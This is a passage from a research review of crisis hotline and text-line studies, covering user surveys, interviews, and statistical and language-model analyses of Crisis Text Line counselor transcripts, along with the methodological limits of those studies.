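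The survey also asked whether four feelings had changed. The table shows the answers of texters who responded to each question.

| Feeling | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 49% | 42% | 8% |
| Depressed | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Overwhelmed | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| Suicidal (only texters with suicidal thoughts) | 60% | 33% | 7% |

The published percentages are lower because they include the roughly 24% of texters who skipped these questions. With them included, 46% of suicidal texters felt less suicidal. Either way, the most common answer about depression was no change, even though nearly nine in ten texters had called the conversation helpful.

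Compared with texters aged 14 to 24, those aged 13 or younger had 1.47 times the odds of finding the conversation helpful. But the suicidal texters in the younger group also had 1.56 times the odds of feeling more suicidal afterwards.

The strongest predictor of every survey answer was whether texters felt that the counselor was genuinely concerned about them. Of those who strongly agreed, 98% found the conversation helpful, compared with 15% of those who strongly disagreed. Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* links these ratings to how closely counselors matched the texter's message length, formality and speed. But texters rated the concern and the result in the same survey, minutes after the conversation. Someone who feels relieved will probably think well of the counselor too, so the correlation between the two ratings doesn't show that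 concern produced the relief.

Unanswered surveys are a larger problem. The true share of texters who found the conversation helpful would be about 20% if none of the nonrespondents did, and 97% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible. Gould and colleagues weighted the respondents to resemble all texters on 237 recorded features, and the sample's profile barely changed. But weighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for not responding, such as annoyance with the counselor. The study also excluded conversations with fewer than ten messages, which probably removed many texters who gave up early.

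In a similar survey of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's chat service, 67% of users found the chat helpful, about 20 percentage points lower than at Crisis Text Line. Yet 45% of the chat service's suicidal users felt less suicidal afterwards, almost the same share as at Crisis Text Line. Gould and colleagues point out that 84% of the Lifeline's chat users were suicidal, compared with 23% of the texters, and that suicidal people gave somewhat less positive answers. An organization comparing the two services by helpfulness alone could mistake this difference in users for a difference in quality.

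### Callers interviewed two weeks later

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the Lifeline in 2020 and 2021, before it was renamed in 2022. The interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call. Almost 98% of callers said the call had helped at least a little, and 88% said it had helped stop them from killing themselves. But 41% had thought about killing themselves since the call.

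These answers are compatible, since a call can get someone through a night without ending their suicidal thoughts. However, they come from a favorable sample, because counselors chose whom to approach and didn't approach callers who needed emergency services.

Callers also rated how well the counselor had connected with them, worked with them on their problems and dealt with their safety. Higher ratings on all three scales went with better results on all three outcomes. One step up on the connection scale went with double the odds that the caller said the call had helped a lot rather than a little, but only about a quarter lower odds of renewed suicidal thoughts. The weaker result is more informative because reporting suicidal thoughts doesn't involve judging the call. Still, callers who feel suicidal again may remember the counselor less kindly.

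Callers who had made a safety plan for future crises were also more likely to say that the call had helped a lot (77%, compared with 59% of those without a plan), but they were not significantly less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. The plans may still have helped, because they are meant to keep people safe when such thoughts return, and the study didn't measure whether they did.

The study also contains an example of confounding. Half of the callers who were already in mental health treatment had suicidal thoughts again, compared with a third of the others. The researchers reasonably suggest that callers in treatment had more persistent problems, not that treatment made them worse. Similar differences between callers could explain part of the association with counselor behavior, because the researchers chose not to adjust for callers' risk at the time of the call. They argued that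 counselors try to change that risk, so adjusting for it might hide part of their effect, but this argument doesn't apply to past suicide attempts, which counselors can't change.

Older studies offer some support for measuring outcomes at the end of a call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) covered 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal, about half of whom took part in a follow-up within three weeks. Their hopelessness decreased during the call and kept decreasing afterwards. Gould and colleagues summarize a companion study of suicidal callers, in which intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of suicidality two to three weeks later. An immediate outcome can therefore identify who remains at risk, although this doesn't show that the call changed anyone's risk.

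### A stricter definition of success

*Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* (Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues, 2024), a study of the American National Child Abuse Hotline's text and chat service, used a much higher standard for success. A conversation counted as successful only if the help-seeker gave the best possible answer to all five survey questions. They had to feel a lot more hopeful, a lot more informed, a lot better prepared and less stressed, and consider chat or text a good way to get help.

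Of the 314 conversations, 45 (14%) met this standard. If the researchers had used only the question about whether chat or text was a good way to get help, 205 (65%) would have counted as successful. The researchers deliberately selected satisfied, dissatisfied and mixed help-seekers from the 1,153 conversations in July 2020, so neither figure is a success rate for the hotline.

The counselors, most of whom had master's degrees, often paraphrased, reflected feelings, validated and praised. But successful conversations tended to contain fewer statements about emotions than less successful ones, and the counselors' comments in those conversations were more specific to the situation. In one, for example, the counselor repeated back that people were screaming at a boy and might be behaving aggressively toward him.

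This doesn't mean that counselors should talk less about feelings, because they may offer more comfort to the most upset people, who are also the least likely to give five perfect survey answers. This is the responsiveness problem from psychotherapy research. The finding about specific comments is less open to this objection, since a counselor can be specific with anyone, although some help-seekers give more details to work with.

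In *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) trained a machine learning model to predict the outcomes of suicide prevention chats from their content, then identified the counselor messages that most influenced its predictions. This method can search far more text than human coders can. But as with therapists' praise, a message such as "I'm glad you feel calmer" may predict a good outcome only because the person already feels better.

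### What young adults disliked

Surveys with fixed questions rarely show why a conversation disappointed someone. LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, interviewed 39 people aged 18 to 25 in Oregon who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Of these, 26 had used a crisis text service.

Participants' main complaint was that the conversations felt generic. One, who had texted about four times, described "the same deal every time": a counselor acknowledged that things seemed difficult, asked about feelings and advised finding a distraction. Another compared the counselors to automated customer service. A third asked not to receive breathing exercises because they didn't work for him, but the counselor sent them anyway.

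Raters who grade single replies could easily miss this repetition, and even raters who read a whole conversation could miss it where it ran across separate conversations. Human counselors are not a uniformly high standard of comparison, because this fault is similar to that of the AI systems that repeated the same supportive tactics from reply to reply.

Some participants also felt that counselors moved on to resources too quickly. This seems to contradict Cox and colleagues' finding that problem-solving grew faster in resolved chats. Statistical studies of transcripts also link more time in the later stages of a conversation to higher satisfaction. LaForge and colleagues suggest that good counselors can move on sooner because they build rapport efficiently, while these participants may have met counselors who moved on without building it. This is plausible, but counselors may also find it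 easier to move on when the person already feels better. In either case, telling every counselor to start problem-solving sooner could backfire.

The interviews also show why repeat use is a poor measure of benefit. One participant kept texting even though the replies helped little, because in a crisis they turned to whatever help came to mind first. They also said that recognizing they needed help and asking for it was usually calming in itself, so their distress could fall during a conversation even if the counselor's replies didn't help.

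The sample was small, 85% of participants were LGBTQ+, and all participants lived in one state, so the study cannot show how common these complaints are. No participant reported that a text service had made their distress worse.

### Behaviors that recur and who rated them

Across these studies, better outcomes are associated with a personal connection, which researchers call good contact, engagement or genuine concern. Both the phone and chat studies also link better outcomes to working on the problem together. The child abuse hotline study links them to replies tailored to the person, and a lack of tailored replies came up as a problem in the interviews. The evidence for active listening techniques is weaker when researchers measure them separately.

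The agreement is less impressive once we consider where the ratings came from.

| Study | Who described the helper's behavior | Who judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mishara and colleagues, phone calls | Observers listening to the call | Observers listening to the same call |
| Cox and colleagues, chats | Coders reading the transcript | Coders reading the same transcript |
| Gould and colleagues, text survey | The texter | The texter, in the same survey |
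| Gould and colleagues, phone interviews | The caller | The caller, in the same interview |
| Schwab-Reese and colleagues, texts and chats | Researchers reading the transcript | The help-seeker, in a survey |

In the first four studies, both judgments came from the same person or the same conversation, so a general impression could have influenced both. Cox and colleagues reduced this risk by having different coders rate the style and outcome of each chat. In the phone interviews, the three ratings of counselors correlated at 0.56 to 0.71, which suggests that callers only partly distinguished between connection, problem-solving and safety. Only the child abuse hotline study obtained its two judgments independently, and in that study the more successful conversations contained fewer statements about emotions. The evidence therefore seems to support recommending tailored replies more than it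 supports recommending more expressions of warmth.

### Missing comparison groups

The other main problem, which better ratings would not solve, is that most of these studies lack a group of similar people who had no conversation. People contact a crisis line when they feel especially bad. If someone's distress moves between 4 and 8 out of 10 over an evening and they text only when it reaches 8, it will probably be lower an hour later whether or not a counselor replies. According to the Dutch study, ethical considerations limit the use of adequate control groups, since a service cannot leave suicidal people without an answer.

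*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on easily accessible services for suicidal adults. It covers 24 studies published since 2005, including nine of phone services and seven of text-based ones. Distress and suicidal thoughts consistently fell among users of these services, except for an online peer forum where 53% of surveyed users reported no change and 12% felt worse. Most of the evidence concerned short-term effects. The review didn't formally assess the studies' quality, and it excluded services for people under 18, who are among the main users of text lines.

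Consistent results are weaker evidence when the studies share a flaw. If distress tends to fall after people reach out, before-and-after studies will find improvement even for services that do nothing. Spahn and colleagues call for randomized trials where feasible. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* found only one such trial that measured later outcomes.

Researchers can compare counselors with different training without leaving anyone without help. The 2026 review includes a study of 1,507 monitored calls in which callers improved more by the end of the call if their counselor had taken a course in suicide intervention. In the Dutch study, which was controlled but not randomized, training chat counselors in motivational interviewing made no difference to outcomes. A Canadian study of 1,206 calls found no significant differences between volunteers and paid staff. These comparisons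 can show whether a kind of training or staffing improves results, but not how much callers gain from having a conversation at all.

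## Statistical studies of Crisis Text Line transcripts

Most crisis line studies drew their descriptions of the counselor's behavior and their judgments of the outcome from the same person or the same conversation. Text services make it easier to get the two from separate sources, because software can measure what the counselor wrote while the texter reports the outcome.

In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Tim Althoff, Kevin Clark and Jure Leskovec measured counseling conversations by their outcomes. They studied 80,885 conversations, about 3.2 million messages, that 408 counselors held between November 2013 and November 2014. They don't name the service, but the project's page at Stanford SNAP, a research group, directs researchers to Crisis Text Line for the data.

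After each conversation, texters received the question "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" They answered it in 15,555 conversations (19.2%). Althoff and colleagues counted "better" as a success and grouped "same" with "worse", so keeping a desperate person from getting worse counted as a failure. As in the later surveys, we don't know how the texters who didn't answer felt.

### Comparing counselors instead of conversations

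Althoff and colleagues mainly compared successful with unsuccessful counselors, because the result of a single conversation depends partly on luck. A counselor who does everything right will sometimes leave the texter feeling no better, but over many conversations the luck should even out. They also wanted to find strategies that a service could teach and that work whatever the texter's problem is.

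The study started from the 113 counselors who had more than 15 rated conversations of at least 30 messages. The 40 most successful had success rates between 66.3% and 85.5%, and the 40 least successful between 42.1% and 58.6%.

Sixteen ratings give only a rough estimate of a counselor's success rate. If the true rate is 62%, the rate in 16 conversations will be off by 12 percentage points or more about a third of the time, so some counselors with close to 16 ratings probably ranked high or low by chance. The study also measured counselors' language in the same conversations it used to rank them, so a run of easy texters could have both improved a counselor's rating and changed how the counselor wrote.

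Later data nevertheless suggest that the differences between counselors are real. In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how well Crisis Text Line conversations ended, from 1 to 5. They split each counselor's first 50 conversations into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and compared the average scores. The two averages correlated at 0.45, compared with 0.009 when they came from different counselors. Counselors with at least 125 conversations scored higher on average in their last 50 than in their first 50, but 36% of them did not improve.

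Successful counselors might also simply have had easier texters. In 2013 and 2014, counselors picked texters from a queue, so they could have avoided difficult ones. But successful and less successful counselors both took the texter at the top of the queue about 60% of the time, worked similar shifts and handled about two conversations at once.

The two groups also dealt with similar problems. Success rates ranged from 57% for conversations about suicide to 71% for those about family, so the mix of problems could affect a group's overall rate. But if both groups had the published success rate for each problem, their different mixes would produce a gap of only 0.4 percentage points, and the actual gap was about 19. This doesn't rule out differences in severity, since two people who text about depression can be in very different states.

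### Replies to near-identical openings

Some differences between counselors already appeared in their replies to the texter's first long message, which usually explains what is wrong. To compare these replies fairly, Althoff and colleagues looked for conversations in which this message was nearly the same.

The researchers turned each opening message into a list of numbers, one for each pair of neighboring words. A pair got a higher number if it was frequent in that message and rare elsewhere, a weighting known as TF-IDF. They grouped openings with similar lists into clusters and kept only dense clusters with at least ten neighbors, which left 4,829 of 12,770 openings. They then searched the counselors' replies for typical phrases, such as "that sounds like". They counted this phrase as a check question because it lets the texter confirm or correct the counselor's understanding.

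| Counselor's reply to a near-identical opening | More successful counselors | Less successful counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a check question | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter or shows appreciation | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Contains a hedge such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Expresses surprise | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Average length in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |

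All the differences except the one for surprise were statistically significant. A rater could observe every behavior in the table from this reply alone, so these findings are the most favorable to grading single replies.

Even so, one reply is weak evidence about the counselor. Suppose a reply is equally likely to have come from either group. If it contains a check question, the chance that the counselor is in the successful group rises to 75%. But most replies don't contain one, and its absence lowers the chance only to 48%. A rubric that takes off a point for every reply without a check question would penalize successful counselors on seven out of eight of their replies.

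The openings were also imperfectly matched. Successful counselors received slightly longer ones (12.1 words against 10.7), and conversations with longer openings went well more often. When the opening was short and vague, all counselors tended to write more than the texter had, but successful ones did so by a wider margin.

### Templated replies

Althoff and colleagues also measured how "templated" each reply was by counting how many similar replies counselors had given. Successful counselors used fewer common replies, and their replies repeated less of the texter's wording. They asked check questions more often, but apparently adapted them to what the texter had said.

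A rater who sees only one reply cannot tell whether the counselor writes the same thing to everybody, so a sentence like "It takes courage to reach out" seems thoughtful even when it is routine.

Templating did not differ significantly between conversations that went well and those that went badly. If original replies directly made texters feel better, we would expect a difference there too. Perhaps counselors who use original wording take more trouble in general, and something else they do helps texters. The successful counselors also wrote longer messages throughout the conversation, and message length, too, differed more between groups of counselors than between good and bad conversations.

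Other evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Buda, Tripodi and colleagues (2024), in *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations*, drew samples from 404,017 Crisis Text Line conversations between 2017 and 2023 in which texters had rated the counselor's concern. They trained statistical models on 50,000 of these conversations and tested them on another 10,000. To measure templating, they compared each counselor message with the 500 most common ones. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of templated messages was associated with 6% lower odds of a good rating. If 86% of texters rated a counselor as concerned, 6% lower odds would correspond to about 85%.

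In the same data, counselors who wrote more words in total got better ratings, but those who wrote much more than the texter in each exchange got worse ones. That partly conflicts with the earlier finding about answering a short message at length. However, a texter who sends two-word replies may already be dissatisfied, in which case the imbalance is a result of the poor conversation.

Counselors seem to grow less formulaic with practice. In *Finding Your Voice*, Zhang, Filbin and colleagues (2019) followed more than 3,400 counselors and found that their language became more varied over time, both within each counselor's conversations and between counselors. But variety is a poor predictor of which counselors will improve. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues used it to make that prediction and were right 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

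### Adapting when a conversation goes badly

To find out whether counselors notice that a conversation is going wrong, Althoff and colleagues divided every conversation into five equal parts. For each part, they pooled the words successful counselors used in conversations that ended well and, separately, in those that ended badly. They calculated the cosine distance between the two pools, which is 0 if the pools have the same weighted mix of words and 1 if they have no words in common. They repeated this for the less successful counselors.

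At the start of a conversation, counselors wrote in much the same way whether it would end well or badly. Their language in the two kinds of conversation then diverged, considerably more for successful counselors than for less successful ones. This difference between the groups was statistically significant in every part of the conversation except the first. Althoff and colleagues conclude that successful counselors are more aware when a conversation is going badly and change their approach in response.

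This fits the idea of responsiveness from psychotherapy research, but it could also reflect which conversations fail. A good counselor probably fails mostly when the texter's situation is unusually hard, and such situations call for different words. A weak counselor may also fail in many ordinary conversations, where the language would resemble that of the successes. The distance between the language of successes and failures would then be larger for good counselors even if they were no better at noticing trouble.

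A rater could judge whether a single reply suits the conversation so far, but could not tell from that reply whether the same counselor would have written something else if the conversation had been going better.

### The five-stage model

Counselors learn to introduce themselves, find out what is wrong and then work on solutions with the texter. Althoff and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to measure how quickly counselors move through these stages. The stages are "hidden" because nobody has labeled them, so the model infers them from the words.

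In the model, every conversation passes through five stages in a fixed order. After each message, the conversation either stays in its current stage or moves to the next. Each stage has its own word frequencies, with separate ones for counselors and texters.

The program learns these frequencies by repeating two steps. It first estimates how likely each message is to belong to each stage, given the current word frequencies and the required order. It then recalculates each stage's word frequencies from the messages that probably belong to it. Every stage starts with the same word frequencies, but because the order is fixed, words from early messages gradually become more frequent in the early stages.

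Once the frequencies have settled, the program finds the most likely sequence of stages for each conversation. Suppose the word "music" makes up 1% of texters' words in stage 4 and 0.1% in stage 3 (invented numbers). The word then favors stage 4 by ten to one, but if the messages after it clearly belong to stage 3, the program will still assign the message containing it to stage 3.

The researchers tried different numbers of stages and chose five because the result was easy to interpret. They named the stages after looking at their typical words:

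| Stage | Typical words of texters | Typical words of counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | hi, hello, name | hi, name, brings |
| Problem introduction | dating, moved, ended | gosh, terrible, hurtful |
| Problem exploration | knows, worry, burden | react, considered, supportive |
| Problem solving | write, music, reading | hobbies, activities, distract |
| Wrap-up | goodnight, bye, thanks | goodnight, anytime, luck |

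They then counted the messages in each stage, using only conversations of 40 to 60 messages so that length would not distort the comparison. They also gave good and bad conversations equal weight. Successful counselors got through the early stages faster, especially the introduction of the problem, and spent more of the conversation on problem solving.

A rater who sees only one reply may recognize it as problem solving but can't tell whether it came too early, too late or after the right amount of listening. The finding about stages therefore depends on looking at whole conversations.

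However, the model detects vocabulary and doesn't measure the quality of the help. Its problem-solving stage contains many words about hobbies, music and distraction, and some of the young adults LaForge and colleagues interviewed complained about this kind of advice. Time in stage 4 could mean that the counselor and texter found a plan together, or that the counselor listed pastimes.

Althoff and colleagues suspected that successful counselors move on faster because they have more control over the conversation. People with less power tend to imitate the other person's style, so the researchers measured how much more likely a counselor was to use a type of small word, such as an article or a preposition, right after the texter had used it. The increase was 3.2 percentage points for less successful counselors and 2.9 for successful ones. The difference is statistically significant but too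 small to give much support to the idea that control explains the faster pace.

### How texters' language changes

If a conversation helps, the texter's language might show it. Althoff and colleagues used standard lists of words for time, people and emotion to track three changes in that language.

Texters began by talking about the past and present and talked more about the future as the conversation went on. Those who later reported feeling better shifted more. They also used fewer words like "I" and "me" relative to words like "she" and "they", although this difference disappeared at the end. Nearly everyone became more positive, but the gap between those who felt better and those who didn't widened over the conversation.

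Counselors may have some influence on these changes. Texters were about 4 to 5% more likely to use words about the future, other people or positive feelings if the counselor's previous message had done so. But as with change talk in motivational interviewing, a texter's words may reflect the counselor's question more than a change of outlook.

The change of perspective, like the stages, is visible only over a whole conversation. When a counselor mentions tomorrow, the texter may answer about tomorrow, but only the later messages can show whether the texter's outlook has shifted or they go straight back to talking about the past.

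Word lists also make mistakes. Tripodi, Buda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics*, tested VADER, a word-list tool that Althoff and colleagues used in their prediction test. On a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), VADER scored "I feel like nobody really cares about me" at 0.85, the same as when "everyone" replaced "nobody". A language model that Tripodi and colleagues trained to account for context gave the "nobody" sentence 0.335.

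They used this model to score every message from texters at imminent risk of suicide, then tested whether scores tended to rise or fall over each conversation. The 59,400 conversations that ended with a safety plan were more likely to show a rising trend than the 24,379 in which a supervisor called for emergency services. Under 1% of conversations showed a significant falling trend, and nearly all of these ended with emergency services. This suggests that the scores track something clinically important, but the trend and the outcome are not independent, because a texter who keeps writing in despair gives the supervisor a reason to call for help.

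Averages also hide how unevenly emotions change during a conversation. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, studied 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with texters who identified as Black. A language model assigned one of 37 emotions to each message. Of these conversations, 90.9% began with a negative emotion and 70.9% ended with a positive one. In between, a negative message was followed by another negative one 84.1% of the time. If that chance stayed constant, a run of negative messages would average about six messages.

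Gong and colleagues grouped the conversations by how the texter's distress changed over time. They found five patterns, including early recovery, late recovery and distress that never resolved, and each accounted for 19 to 22% of conversations. A service that expected distress to fall steadily in every good conversation would misjudge many of them.

Gong and colleagues also looked at how distress changed right after each type of counselor message. It fell slightly after information, suggestions and affirmation, and rose slightly after questions and restatements. Grading each reply by the texter's next message would therefore penalize questions and restatements, even though check questions, which serve much the same purpose, were three times as common among the successful counselors in the 2016 study. Gong and colleagues suggest that a question may bring out more of the problem before things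 improve.

Polite endings complicate all these measures. Althoff and colleagues saw positive language jump at the very end of both good and bad conversations and attributed this to the custom of thanking the counselor. The 70.9% in the grief conversations probably also reflects some politeness, since gratitude was a common final emotion.

### How well transcripts predict the outcome

Althoff and colleagues then tested how well their findings could predict whether a single conversation would succeed. They trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to distinguish the 3,619 unsuccessful conversations longer than 30 messages from an equal number of successful ones, using the first 80% of each conversation. They repeatedly tested the model on conversations that were not used to train it.

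They measured the model's performance by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen successful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Each row in the table adds information to that used in the rows above it.

| Information the model could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hedges | 0.514 |
| Check questions | 0.546 |
| Similarity to the texter's last message | 0.553 |
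| Time spent in each stage | 0.561 |
| Sentiment of the counselor's messages | 0.590 |
| Length of the counselor's messages | 0.596 |
| How these features vary from stage to stage | 0.606 |
| All the counselor's common words and word pairs | 0.652 |
| The texter's words and word pairs | 0.708 |

Using all the information about the counselor, the model ranks about 65 of 100 pairs of conversations correctly, compared with 50 by chance. Adding the time spent in each stage raises that proportion by only 0.008. The model is far too inaccurate to judge an individual conversation, although it could be useful for spotting patterns across thousands. A clear difference between groups of counselors can therefore be of very little use in predicting whether a given texter will feel better.

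The texter's language improves prediction more than any feature of the counselor's strategy does. This is unsurprising, because texters often reveal how they feel. A model with a higher AUC therefore isn't necessarily better at recognizing good counseling.

The researchers left out the last fifth of each conversation for a similar reason. The model's AUC rose to 0.716 when its input included everything the counselor wrote, but it could then use messages that merely report the outcome, such as "I'm glad you feel better." Stopping at 80% removes most goodbyes, but some texters say they feel better before then, and the counselor's wording will reflect that.

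Later studies suggest that predicting outcomes is difficult. Lee, Goldwasser and Schwab Reese (2024) found that the language models they tried, including GPT models, failed to predict the outcomes of crisis conversations from the text, so they added annotations based on expert knowledge. Current models may well do better. When Buda and colleagues predicted ratings of genuine concern from 140 features, their best model averaged 66.2% accuracy across good and poor ratings, compared with 50.8% for random labels. In *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen and colleagues instead predicted disengagement, updating the forecast as the conversation went on.

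### Looking back and pushing forward

*Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, by Justine Zhang and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, measures how counselors choose, in each message, between staying with what the texter has said and moving toward a solution. For example, "It can be overwhelming to go through that on your own" responds to what the texter has already said, while "What do you usually do to help you feel calmer?" moves the conversation toward a solution.

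The method compares how much the messages before a phrase usually vary with how much the replies to it vary. A counselor can ask whether the texter has confided in anyone after almost any message, but most replies are about a friend, a sister or some other confidant. Because the replies vary less than the messages before it, the question is classed as moving the conversation forward. "Sounds frustrating" mostly follows descriptions of frustrating situations, while the replies vary widely, so it is classed as referring back to what the texter has said.

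To calculate this, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil took 351,935 messages each from counselors and texters. They represented every texter message as a point in a space where messages about similar things lie close together. For each counselor phrase, they collected the texter messages that had come after it and found their center. The average distance from the center is the phrase's forwards-range. The backwards-range is the same quantity for the texter messages that had come before the phrase. The phrase's orientation is

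orientation = backwards-range − forwards-range

A positive number means that the phrase pushes forward, and a negative number means that it looks back. With invented ranges, the calculation goes like this:

| Phrase | Backwards-range | Forwards-range | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "confided to anyone" | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| "sounds frustrating" | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

A sentence's orientation is a weighted average of its phrases' orientations. Many messages first acknowledge a feeling and then ask a question, so the researchers recorded the lowest and highest sentence scores in each message. The lowest shows how far the message looks back, and the highest shows how far it pushes forward. The scores don't depend on the texter's reply, so a helpful prompt still counts as pushing forward even if the texter ignores it.

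The program had no labeled phrases to learn from, but its scores make sense. In 400 sentences that Zhang labeled by hand, reflections and affirmations scored as looking back, problem solving scored as pushing forward, and questions that explore the problem scored near zero. Messages also pushed forward more as conversations went on. Of the sentences with a question mark, 39% did not push forward, so the score isn't just a count of questions.

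The researchers then examined 234,433 conversations with at least five counselor messages. For each conversation, they averaged the lowest scores of the counselor's messages and, separately, the highest scores, then compared both averages with two signs of how well the conversation went.

In conversations that texters rated as helpful, both averages were lower, meaning that counselors looked back more and pushed forward less. Counselors looked back less in longer conversations, possibly because texters who don't feel understood keep returning to the same concern. Counselors also pushed forward less in the longest conversations, which may have stalled, and in extremely short ones, which may have ended before they could push forward.

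The length of a conversation is an ambiguous sign of its quality, because a long conversation may be thorough or repetitive. In the 2016 study, successful counselors had longer conversations, averaging 57.0 messages compared with 46.7 for less successful counselors.

To reduce confounding by difficult texters, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also compared 1,495 experienced counselors. They measured orientation in every other conversation and used helpfulness ratings from the ones in between, so no conversation could affect both measures. By then the service assigned texters automatically, so counselors could not choose easy ones. It is harder to determine whether the remaining link is causal.

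Counselors who tended to look back more still got better ratings (a standardized difference of 0.30), and so did those who pushed forward less (0.13). A difference of 0.30 means that a counselor chosen at random from the third who looked back most would have a better rating than one chosen from the rest about 58% of the time. Counselors who pushed forward less also had longer conversations (0.54).

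Each message has an orientation score, so a rater could see whether it looks back. No score is right for a single message, though, because the finding concerns the balance over a whole conversation. The link with conversation length can't be measured from a single reply.

### Whether good counselors move on sooner

The two studies' findings seem to support opposite advice. Successful counselors in the 2016 study reached problem solving sooner, but in the later study, the counselors whom texters found helpful did more to address what the texter had already said and less to move the conversation toward a resolution.

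The measures describe different things, which resolves part of the conflict. A stage is a period of the conversation, whereas orientation describes each message within it. If a texter suggests talking to her boyfriend and the counselor replies that this is a great idea, they are in the problem-solving stage, but the reply is oriented backward. The successful counselors in the 2016 study also looked back right at the start, when they checked that they had understood, which may be why they could leave the early stages sooner.

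Added acknowledgment doesn't fully explain the result. If successful counselors only added acknowledgment and still pushed the conversation forward as much, the most forward sentence in each message should be just as forward in helpful conversations as in others. It was less forward in the helpful ones. But the effect was small between counselors, so it is weak evidence against moving the conversation forward.

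The two studies also measured different outcomes. Althoff and colleagues asked whether texters felt better, while Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used ratings of helpfulness. Someone who feels no better could still rate a patient listener as helpful. The later study also left out conversations that disconnected before the end and those with a suicide risk assessment, in which counselors have to move the conversation forward early. Its results don't apply to some of the people who most need help, or to those who quit early.

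The most plausible reading is that it helps when counselors show understanding early and keep referring to what the texter has said while working on solutions. Researchers could test this by calculating stages and orientation for the same conversations and checking whether texters feel best when counselors reach problem solving early but still return to what the texter has said.

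## Separating a counselor's effect from the texter's situation

A texter's situation may influence both what the counselor writes and how the conversation turns out, even when software measures the writing and the texter reports the outcome. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang and colleagues worked out when researchers can still determine the counselor's effect from records of ordinary conversations.

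The researchers asked whether texters would do better if a crisis line gave more conversations to counselors with a particular habit, such as writing in a positive tone. A crisis line could act on the answer because it decides who responds, even though it can't choose who texts. An experiment could answer the question in principle, but experiments on people in crisis are often not feasible, so the researchers used past conversations.

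### The allocation effect

A tendency is what a counselor usually does over many conversations. The allocation effect is the change in the expected outcome when the service gives a conversation to a counselor with one tendency instead of a counselor with another. For counselors J and K and an outcome *Y*, it is

allocation effect = E[*Y* | J's tendency] − E[*Y* | K's tendency]

Both expectations refer to the same texters. Ordinary records don't provide that comparison, because J's and K's success rates come from the different texters each happened to meet.

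Suppose J and K are equally good, but J mostly works days and K mostly works nights, when conversations are harder (invented numbers):

| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations held by day | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate by day | 90% | 90% |
| Success rate by night | 70% | 70% |
| Overall success rate | 86% | 74% |

J seems better by 12 percentage points. But K would also have succeeded with 86% of J's texters, so the gap splits into two parts:

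86 − 74 = (86 − 86) + (86 − 74) = 0 + 12

J and K do equally well with the same texters, so the allocation effect is zero. The 12 is selection bias, which comes from the difference between J's texters and K's. If J also happened to write longer messages, a researcher who compared only the overall rates would conclude that long messages help.

Conversations at Crisis Text Line do vary by time of day, though not in the way this example assumes. Zhang and colleagues found that 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 AM reached closure, compared with 68% between noon and 6 PM. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations at the morning peak and 22% in the afternoon.

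Researchers often deal with such differences by comparing conversations about the same problem. That adjusts only for what somebody recorded, and nobody records exactly how desperate a texter was. Zhang and colleagues instead relied on how the service assigns texters. Counselors choose their shifts, but the researchers say the service then assigns texters to them at random. Counselors on the same shift should therefore meet similar texters, even in ways that nobody recorded. In the example, J's success rate would match K's both by day and by night, and the false gap would disappear.

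### Behavior that the texter brings out

Counselors also react to texters, which creates a second bias that random assignment doesn't remove. For example, counselors write "you're welcome" when texters thank them, and grateful texters probably give better ratings. The phrase will therefore correlate with good ratings, even though telling counselors to write it more often wouldn't help.

Averaging over a counselor's conversations reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose two identical counselors each have ten conversations, and by chance one gets eight easygoing texters and the other gets four. Counselors write more cheerfully to easygoing texters, who are also easier to satisfy. The counselor with eight of them will therefore seem more cheerful and more successful.

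One remedy is to look only at the counselor's first messages, before the texter has influenced the counselor much, though this excludes most of the conversation. The 2016 study of Crisis Text Line did something similar when it compared replies to near-identical openings.

Zhang and colleagues measured each counselor's average behavior in the even-numbered conversations and their success rate in the odd-numbered ones. A chance run of easygoing texters in one half therefore doesn't affect the measurement in the other. If behavior and success are still related, the reason should be something lasting about the counselor or the shifts they work. Comparing counselors within shifts controls for differences between shifts.

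### Which habits still mattered

The researchers applied both corrections to 4,861 counselors who had held at least 80 conversations each, and used only each counselor's first 80. These counselors were 34% of the total but had handled 83% of all conversations, so the results provide little evidence about volunteers who soon quit.

The study used two outcomes, texters' ratings and whether the conversation reached closure. Texters rated 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. Closure was known for every conversation, and 72% reached it. Counselors who received more ratings did not receive noticeably better ones, so missing ratings probably don't distort comparisons between counselors much. The texters who didn't answer may still have been less satisfied in general.

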